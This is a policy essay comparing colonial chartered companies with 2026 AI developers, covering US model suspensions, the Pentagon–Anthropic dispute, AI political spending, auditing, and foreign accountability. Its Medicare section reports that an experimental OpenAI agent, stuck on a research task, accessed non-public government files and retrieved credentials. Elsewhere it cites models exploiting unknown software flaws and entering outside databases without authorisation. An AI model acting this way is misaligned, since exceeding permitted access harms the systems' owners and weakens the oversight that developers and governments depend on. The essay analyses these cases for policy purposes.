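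Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), its main requirements are that developers of frontier models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents, and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The government could also suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent danger of catastrophe, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. In mid-September the bill was still waiting for a hearing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped to get one in November.

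Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that month. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, while the FRONTIER Act would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

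A company that needs a licence for a model must wait until officials agree, so their delay keeps it off the market, whereas under a power to suspend, the company can go ahead unless officials find a reason to stop it. As Transformer describes it, the FRONTIER Act would create a power to suspend, and a narrower one than Commerce claimed in June, when it gave Anthropic no specific reason.

The critics and the company mostly agree that legal safeguards were missing in June. Anthropic wrote in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a statute and through a fair and transparent process. A few days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power, with an outside risk assessment and protection against political favouritism. Conner wants any restriction to be temporary, with public disclosure, access to the courts and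 possibly a congressional override.

### A charter and an approval compared

An approved developer gets much less than a chartered company did. In 2026 the government allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to sell products they had already built, in a market open to rivals. The nearest equivalent to a charter's privilege may be a place at the framework briefing, since a company that knows how the government will judge a model can prepare.

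| | Charter of the 1600s | US approval in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is permitted | Trade with a named region, and often the government of forts and settlements there | Release of one model, or its use by listed organisations |
| Exclusivity | The grantor's other subjects could not compete | None |
| Term | 15 or 21 years at first for the EIC and VOC; no limit for the HBC | No fixed term |
| Territory | A named region, which the HBC also owned under English law | None; the June controls covered foreign nationals everywhere |
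| Use of force | Soldiers, forts and war, though the EIC gained explicit powers only in 1661 | None |
| Revocation | Varied; three years' notice under the EIC's 1609 charter | By letter, with immediate effect |
| Who is heard | Merchants and investors, but not the governed | The developer, in private talks; no published procedure for users or rivals |

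## Accountability between the licensing state and the company: what carries over to AI

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models off the market with a single letter. The British Parliament also had the legal power to stop the East India Company at any time, yet 91 years passed between Parliament's first inquiry and the end of company rule. Ministers and members of Parliament held back because they needed the company, profited from it, or knew only what it told them. The company, in turn, could not control its own employees in Bengal. If the same causes are present today, the power to block a model may do less good than expected.

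### Dependence on the companies

The British and Dutch states were lenient partly because they needed their companies. The EIC paid the Treasury customs duties and £400,000 a year from Bengal, and the VOC's ships fought in the Dutch Republic's wars.

No AI developer is known to make a comparable payment to Washington. Instead, in the best-documented case, the Pentagon agreed in July 2025 to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. If the government depends on AI developers, that dependence is military. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* repeats a report that US forces also used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's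 leader, Nicolás Maduro. Common Dreams notes that the Army had also made OpenAI's chief product officer a lieutenant colonel in the reserves, along with executives from Meta and Palantir.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to drop them. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential rather than as a risk, to compel Anthropic to supply it without the restrictions.

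Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. But Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if the company did not help during the transition. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos.

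These officials seem to have found Anthropic hard to give up, but they could turn to other companies, whereas eighteenth-century ministers had no alternative to the East India Company. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he "had many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

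Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the appeals court's reasoning.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon relied on | A defence procurement statute, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
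| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing a critic, and Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks, whatever its motives |
| Effect | Found the designation and the wider government ban unlawful | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in defence work |

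The Pentagon can therefore still enforce its own ban. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had to win only once to put contractors who use Claude at risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the case was still open later that month. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

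The importance of AI to the military has so far helped the government in court. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic. It gave less weight to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" than to the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology" during a war.

Some evidence suggests that the state also depends on the industry's growth, though it concerns a chipmaker. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump and his vice president pressed the board to take him back, and it did. Five Democratic senators asked for an explanation. Nvidia's value did not protect it from all political opposition, since leaders of both parties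 in the House supported tighter limits on chip sales to China at the same time.

The comparison partly holds. The US government can punish one developer because it can buy from another, but it has not shown that it could restrain all developers at once. It punished Anthropic for refusing certain uses of its product, though nobody had accused the company of harming the public. The States General did something similar in 1604 and 1605, when it warned the VOC's directors to fight harder. A state that depends on an industry for its defence may be strict mainly with companies that supply too little.

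### Political money

Many of the politicians who might have restrained the EIC owned its stock, wanted its jobs for their relatives, or had made fortunes in its service. An estimated 60 to 100 members of Parliament held its stock. Dalrymple's claim that about one in twenty members sat on its board is less reliable, because that would be about 28 people in a Commons of 558, and the board had only 24 seats.

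AI money reaches American politics largely through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The two networks that dominated in 2026 disagreed about regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their totals after the vote, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* names more of their backers.

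| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic and Amodei, among others |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| New York primary | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

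Election filings give a slightly lower figure for the New York race. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of the filings, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, lost, but Leading the Future gained no obvious ally because the winner had also backed AI safety legislation.

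By late October, only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links their change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. According to Bot Mutiny, Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. If the watchdog is right, the filings do not fully show how the network used its money.

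The network spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to NDTV Profit. It was the network's most expensive general election race, and she lost in a heavily Republican state. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

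Such a public defeat is a good reason to doubt the comparison with the EIC, because a lobby that controlled the legislature would be unlikely to suffer one. But the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, so Republicans who took AI money might have lost even without it. Leading the Future's 41 winners included many candidates in safe seats, where its money probably bought goodwill more than votes.

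Legislators moved towards stricter rules after the election. Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and might proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. None of this had produced a law by the start of December, and the new Congress had yet to meet. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take business away from their committees.

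This parallel is also only partial. AI companies and their backers can spend money against a politician who supports regulation, but they want different things and spend against each other. Both networks still support the development of AI, so voters who want much less of it have no comparable fund. Legislators may also gain a more personal stake. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and members of Congress can now buy them where ethics rules allow, much as members of Parliament bought East India stock.

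### Information from the company

The Board of Control could read the company's papers and rewrite its orders, but it relied on the company's much larger staff to gather the facts and draft nearly everything.

American officials who evaluate AI models have even less to work with. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has an annual budget of $15 million according to Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, or $10 million according to the Associated Press. Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, wants the budget raised to at least $100 million. Developers submit models voluntarily and can stop at any time, and the center cannot delay a release. A different bureau in the Commerce Department can block a model through export controls, and in June it acted after a complaint from another company.

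California's frontier AI law is based on the premise that developers know more about their systems than the state does. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims, an approach that a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), defends as a way to learn about risks before writing stricter rules. The report also says that California needs better evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents. Experts who can evaluate companies' claims often have other job offers. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, although another writer joined California's Office of Emergency Services.

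Private auditors could add expertise, but developers would choose and pay them, as the White House accord already provides. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed auditor that found an imminent danger of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. Sexton supports the general idea but warns that auditors who depend on developers' fees could approve models without real scrutiny. He also notes that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released.

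Who can replace an auditor may matter more than who pays it. From 1793 the Board of Control's salaries came from the revenue of the company's territories, but ministers appointed its members and the directors could not dismiss them. A developer that picks its own auditor can avoid a strict one or decline to rehire it. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would require the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on whether auditors remained independent. These reports could reveal an industry-wide problem, but probably too late to correct a lenient audit of a particular model.

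Anyone with access to a model can test it directly, which gives today's officials one large advantage over the Board, whose members could not inspect Bengal from London. The California court found that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate every new Claude model before military use, without Anthropic's supervision. Such tests are a real check on a company's claims about a finished product, but they reveal little about how the company trained it, what happened during development, or how its staff use more advanced, unreleased models.

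Of the four historical failures, this one has the closest parallel in 2026. The Board of Control could at least demand the East India Company's correspondence, while the federal government's evaluators can only request information from AI developers.

### Agents who exceed their orders

The East India Company's servants took presents, traded for themselves and started wars before London could reply. The directors had given them wide powers and had few ways to monitor them.

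AI agents are systems that can act for a user with little supervision, for example by writing and running code. The Carnegie report says models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation. The California court accepted that such systems can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act on their own. Like the directors, developers and their customers have therefore handed over powers they cannot fully monitor, and may discover misuse only afterwards.

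A fair objection is that a software fault is not disobedience. Company servants knowingly broke their orders to get rich, whereas an AI system earns no salary and has no family or retirement to fund. Cornwallis reduced private trade by paying officials properly, but no similar incentive would work on a model. Engineers have to change its training, its instructions or its access to other systems.

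The directors waited months for an answer from Bengal, while a developer can record every action an AI agent takes and review it the same day. But an agent can do a great deal before anyone checks, and thousands of copies of one model may share the same fault.

People can misuse an agent too. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes a report that a contractor gave a personal agent access to a Pentagon network, where it ran for about two months and apparently sent passwords to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations had no merit. If they were true, the contractor would have exceeded his authority by connecting the agent, before the agent did anything.

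The comparison between company officials and AI agents is useful for questions of supervision, but it is a poor guide to motive and fails completely on punishment. Parliament could put Warren Hastings of the East India Company on trial, but no court can try a model. Unless the law makes a developer or user responsible for what an agent does, each may be able to blame the other or say that nobody intended the result.

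### Which old controls would transfer

Fixed terms worked because a company wanted something that only the state could renew. Parliament examined the East India Company (EIC) before renewing its privileges, and an expiring licence led to the 1857 inquiry into the Hudson's Bay Company. An AI developer has no monopoly to lose. New models also appear every few months, so an approval that lasted years would often outlast the model it covered. Developers are also unlikely to need a public rescue like the loan the EIC received alongside the Regulating Act. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares, even though the Pentagon's ban was still in force.

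Regular inquiries could instead come before the renewal of something that does expire, such as a government contract or an auditor's licence. A contract would give officials some influence, but the Pentagon used its contract with Anthropic to demand fewer restrictions. Expiry dates may be more useful for limiting what the government can do. Sexton wants any decision to block or release a model to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a final order to suspend a model would last 90 days, and the government could renew it only if it found a new reason to fear a catastrophe.

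Compulsory access to papers is the old control that would transfer best, because it does not depend on a monopoly or a loan. For an AI developer, the papers would be test results, incident records and accounts of how staff use unreleased models. The right would need to carry a penalty for refusal. In the 1620s the VOC's shareholders won the right to an audit by their own representatives, but Amsterdam's directors refused to open the books. The Board of Control, by contrast, could ask a court to enforce its orders. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report serious incidents, but the version introduced in July gave officials no power to demand documents. Trahan's new draft would reportedly expand the reporting requirements and add disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors.

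Officials could abuse this access. The California court concluded that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and a company might reasonably hesitate to give that administration sensitive records. A law could limit what officials may demand and let developers challenge a demand before a judge.

An independent supervisor would need protection from the president as well as from the developers. The Board of Control was fairly independent of the company, apart from its share of appointments to company jobs, but it was part of the government and supported ministers' wars. Sexton sees a similar danger in letting the executive branch decide on AI releases, since a future administration could use the power for reasons other than safety. Private auditors would be more independent of the White House but less independent of the companies. A public body with its own statute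 could combine public supervision with private auditing by assigning an auditor to each developer and funding the work through a levy on all of them. The body would still need enough money to compete with developers for staff.

The biggest difference from the old companies is that several AI developers compete to sell similar products. Competition lets officials compare one company's claims with another's and act against one company without losing the technology. Rivals may also report each other's faults, although the complaint that led to the June letter shows that such reports need checking.

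Competition can also penalize a company for being cautious. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. Seventeen former national security officials later warned the D.C. Circuit that companies would stop setting safeguards if the Pentagon could punish any it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The EIC's overseers supervised only one company, but a supervisor of AI would have to apply the same rules to every frontier developer. Otherwise, customers, including the government, could take their business to the least careful one.

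## Accountability to people abroad: what carries over to AI

The strongest objection to comparing AI developers with chartered companies is that AI developers do not rule anyone. A farmer in Bengal had to pay the East India Company's taxes, whereas a student in Nairobi who dislikes one company's chatbot can switch to another's. If AI companies do not govern people abroad, they may owe those people no more than other exporters do.

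### Whether AI firms rule anyone

To rule people, a company must make rules that bind them, be able to enforce those rules, and leave them no practical way out. The EIC met all three conditions in Bengal after 1765, using tax collectors and soldiers. The HBC came close in the northern forests after 1821 without an army, by controlling ammunition and credit.

| | Rules | Enforcement | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
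| Foreign user of a US model | Terms of use, which the company can change | The company closes the account | Usually easy: a rival's model, or a free one |
| Foreign ministry that has built services on one model | The same terms, and limits on what the model will answer | The company withdraws the service | Possible, but slow and expensive |
| Bystander harmed by a model | None | None | None, since the bystander never signed up |

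Of the people abroad whom AI developers affect, users have the weakest grounds for saying that anyone rules them. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, a customer in India could switch to GPT-5.5 the same day. The Commerce Department made the rule that excluded foreigners, and Anthropic only carried it out. A US official's decision to exclude people by nationality is closer to government than anything in a company's terms of use.

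A ministry that depends on a developer is a harder case. *The Invisible Charter* argues that the developer will end up governing, as it says the EIC did. A developer can put pressure on a ministry that would need a year to rebuild its systems. But the ministry has its own laws, police and budget, whereas the nawab of Bengal depended on a company that also controlled the only important army. Dependence would start to look like rule if a ministry gave up a preferred policy to keep the service. The Indian government made no known concession of this kind in June.

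Citizens may have less choice of supplier than their ministry. Arun reports that in the Argentine province of Salta, the Ministry of Early Childhood worked with Microsoft on a system to predict which girls were likely to become pregnant as teenagers. The girls could not change supplier because they were not Microsoft's customers. But the province had chosen the system and could drop it, so any complaint the girls had was first against their own government.

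A developer can seriously harm bystanders even though it does not govern them. Their position is like that of people who live downstream from a factory in another country.

The objection therefore defeats the claim that AI firms govern people abroad, but not the demand that these firms answer for harm. The Bandanese were not the VOC's subjects when Coen's fleet arrived in 1621, but they already needed a way to hold the company to account and had none.

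### Who had a say in the June cut-off

The Commerce Department sent its letter of 12 June without warning, and the State Department had not reviewed it. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter's definition of foreign nationals also covered organisations incorporated outside the United States.

India had particular reason to feel ignored. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that India had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme, weeks before the curbs. *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* (Financial Express) reports that some Indian companies and government agencies had received early access to Mythos earlier in June to evaluate it for security work. Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest IT services company, had just announced a partnership with Anthropic that included 50,000 licences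 for its staff.

A senior Indian official told Das and Aryan that the government would raise the issue of access through diplomatic channels. The official expected the lasting damage to be to Anthropic's revenue and left companies to sort out their own losses. A customer with other suppliers might respond this way, which supports the view that Anthropic did not rule India.

Indian businesses disagreed about how much they had lost. Neehar Pathare, who runs the cybersecurity firm 63SATS, said companies would now take weeks instead of hours to fix flaws in their software. Pankit Desai of Sequretek, another security firm, thought losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but called the loss of Mythos 5 a setback. Both men sell security services and neither gave measurements, so their estimates are rough.

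Others took the cut-off as an argument for independence. The Indian Express's *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026) quotes Pratyush Kumar, whose company Sarvam AI builds Indian models, on the difference between having access to a technology and owning it. It also reports that many people in Europe and the UK saw the episode as a stark reminder of their reliance on American suppliers.

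All of these people were reacting to a decision the US government had already made. Foreign institutions also waited longest to regain access. An Indian engineer at one of the US organisations approved on 26 June could use Mythos 5 again four days before a bank in Mumbai could.

The same problem could arise before a model's release. Conner says it is unclear whether the unpublished US review framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an allied government could not test a new model until the US review was finished, even if the model was about to go on sale in that country.

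Developers can also neglect foreign users even when no government orders them to. Arun cites a report that Microsoft first tried out its Bing chatbot, Sydney, in India. Users there complained about its disturbing conversations, but the company apparently took little notice until a *New York Times* columnist described the same behaviour.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to the company's statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

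When OpenAI's model had trouble finding what it was looking for, it gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the portal holds aggregate figures and is separate from the systems that handle personal claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed medical records. It later found that its models had also accessed systems at three other Australian public bodies, though at least some of that material was public.

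Most of what followed can be dated from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes their contents.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files on the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, during a review that followed the Hugging Face attack in July |
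| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials hear of it |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public in New York |
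| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

OpenAI first notified the Australian government 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after its staff had recorded it, though it could have done so in August. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-compiled article, says Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was told. If so, OpenAI missed an easy opportunity to disclose the incident, though it is not clear that Altman knew about it by then.

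The email also gave the agency an incomplete account. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company's public statement at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Australian investigators could examine their own server, but only OpenAI had the records of what the model had been trying to do.

At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had delayed because it wanted more facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said its staff had treated it as a technical matter. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that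 the company had been trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions". No Australian rule specified whom OpenAI should notify or how soon.

The committee was a real forum, where elected Australians questioned a senior executive in public less than two weeks after the government disclosed the incident, and obtained admissions from him. Isbister's 1847 petition against the Hudson's Bay Company never got such a hearing.

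But the committee had little power over OpenAI. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, and a committee in Sydney cannot easily compel a witness who stays in the United States. The committee could not fine the company either. HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation does not establish that the access was legal.

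Kwon said OpenAI had changed its practice, and some evidence supports this. The company now monitors models in real time during training, and it told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours. Public embarrassment seems to have worked as a sanction here. It might work less well for a country whose complaints get little international attention. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents, and its chief strategy officer is unlikely to visit most of them.

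Australians also got an incomplete account from their own government. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident but, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out, did not publish the review's findings. The government was therefore asking companies to be more open than it had been itself.

### What sovereign states can do

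Australia could respond to the breach by planning a law. This is the main difference from the company-states, which governed places whose rulers they had defeated, bypassed or made dependent. Today nearly everyone affected by an American AI model lives under a government that can tax, fine or ban the company that made it. That power helps less when the company has little interest in doing business there.

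#### The European Union

The EU has the strongest legal powers of any government outside the United States and China. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if a company offers them on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based. The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

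The Commission can demand documents and test a model, either itself or through experts it appoints. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding documents or refusing access for testing. The VOC's shareholders had no such penalty to use against their directors.

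Even this law might not have covered a breach like the one in Australia. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's experimental model was for internal use only. The Act also defines serious incidents mainly by outcomes such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, so access to aggregate health statistics might not qualify.

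The EU would also have had little use for these powers during the June cut-off. Under the Act, the Commission can take a harmful model off the European market, but it cannot make the US government allow a useful one back on.

#### Countries with less bargaining power

Australia offers AI companies far fewer customers than the EU does, but it plans to go further in some respects. According to press reports that Bot Mutiny summarises, the government is considering six duties for AI companies. Companies would have to keep models secure throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish their safety frameworks, and keep up with new standards. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government expects to introduce a bill in 2027.

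The duty to keep models secure during development targets the kind of testing that went wrong in June. It will be hard to enforce because the testing happens on a company's own computers, mostly abroad. An Australian regulator could evaluate a model the company supplied, but it would probably learn about an unreleased model only if the company reported it.

The review also asked officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. This would address the gap in responsibility when an agent does something nobody ordered. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants executives to be criminally liable because he thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt. A criminal law would be hard to apply to executives who live in California, but a conviction could damage a company that wanted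 Australian government contracts.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome compulsory incident reporting. They admitted that they currently decide for themselves whether to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. Their support makes a reporting law more likely to pass, but it is weaker evidence of how they would react to inspections or criminal liability, which would burden them more.

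Australia also has some bargaining power, because both companies have asked it to change its copyright law before they invest in training models there. ČT24 says the government has refused to exempt them. Some of Australia's security agencies favour local training because it would give the government "access and influence" over leading systems. It might, but a government that has worked hard to attract data centres may hesitate to punish the companies that use them. British ministers had a similar conflict of interest when the EIC's revenue helped fund the Treasury.

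After the cut-off, debate in India was mostly about finding alternatives. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that proposals included a fund of $5 billion a year and greater use of open-source models. Paras Chopra, the founder of an Indian research lab, said that building a model as good as Fable 5 was mainly a matter of money and computing power. Leading American developers have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and India has far fewer. Sridhar Vembu of Zoho opposed spending tens of billions of public money on the problem and wanted Indian organisations to adopt smaller open-source models, including Chinese ones.

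Vembu's proposal is cheaper, and it would protect users from what happened in June, because nobody can switch off a model by letter once an Indian company has the files on its own servers. Chinese developers could stop releasing new versions, and an older model might fall behind, but users would have time to adjust. Even an imperfect second source of supply helps, much as a second buyer helped people selling furs at Red River.

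Small or poor countries have fewer options because a company can leave if one of them passes a strict law. Arun therefore argues for coordinated regulation. A group of countries could adopt the same reporting rule and share what they learn. Companies would then find it harder to ignore any one of them, and no country would need a large evaluation office of its own.

### New rulers, same lack of voice

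Governments replaced the EIC as ruler in 1858 and the HBC in 1870. The people they governed gained almost no say over their new rulers, except at Red River, where people had taken up arms. Critics had good reasons to want both companies out of government, but the politicians who arranged the transfers answered to voters in Britain and Canada, and they mostly solved the problems those voters cared about. Anyone who proposes stricter US control of AI developers on behalf of people everywhere should explain why the result would be different.

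The June cut-off is a small example of what could go wrong. It was the strictest control the US government had placed on an AI developer, and it treated foreigners as the risk. A better American law could still overlook them. If it had required developers to report incidents only to the US government, US officials might have known about the Medicare breach in August while the Australian government waited to be told.

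Mill's warning about leaving India to distant voters partly applies to AI. American voters would notice a model that shut down hospitals in Ohio, but might never hear about one that gave harmful answers in a language few of them speak.

The parallel with 1858 is limited, though, because Indians then had no national government that could pass its own laws or fine a company. Australia and India can do both today, and stricter American control would not change that. They would still have to find out about local harm and protect access to services their people rely on, because the United States is unlikely to do either for them.

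### Whether American control would help people abroad anyway

The best argument for stricter US control is that it could prevent a catastrophe that would harm people far beyond the United States, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or an attack on the world's banks. The United States also has the best chance of preventing one, because most leading developers have their staff, computers and unreleased models within reach of its courts and inspectors. People in Kenya or Brazil could benefit from an American safety test without voting or paying for it.

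The Medicare case supports this argument. The breach began in OpenAI's testing, where an American inspector might have insisted on better limits before the model reached an Australian website. Australia could discover the harm only afterwards. For accidents during development, stricter US supervision might do more for people abroad than their own governments could.

This argument is strongest when everyone faces the same danger, and weaker when a control protects one country but leaves another exposed. If Mythos 5 was dangerous because it could find ways into computer systems, shutting it down for everyone also protected Indian banks from attackers. But between 26 and 30 June, selected American organisations could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems while Indian ones could not. Pathare called the cut-off an "asymmetry of defence", a description that fits those four days best. A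 gap that short probably did little harm, but a gap of a year could do a great deal.

Arun gives American voters a selfish reason to care about such gaps. She compares harmful AI to pesticides that the United States bans at home but lets companies export, and that then return on imported food. Similarly, a model that is unsafe in another country could help criminals there attack American targets. This gives Washington a reason to prevent some foreign harms, but not those that affect only people abroad, such as a biased welfare system in another country.

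Washington also doesn't need to keep other governments uninformed to prevent a catastrophe. Secrecy may be necessary for a few days while engineers fix a dangerous flaw, but it is much harder to justify for months. A US reporting law could require a developer to notify the affected foreign government at the same time as Washington. If OpenAI had had that duty, Australia would probably have heard about the Medicare breach in mid-August.
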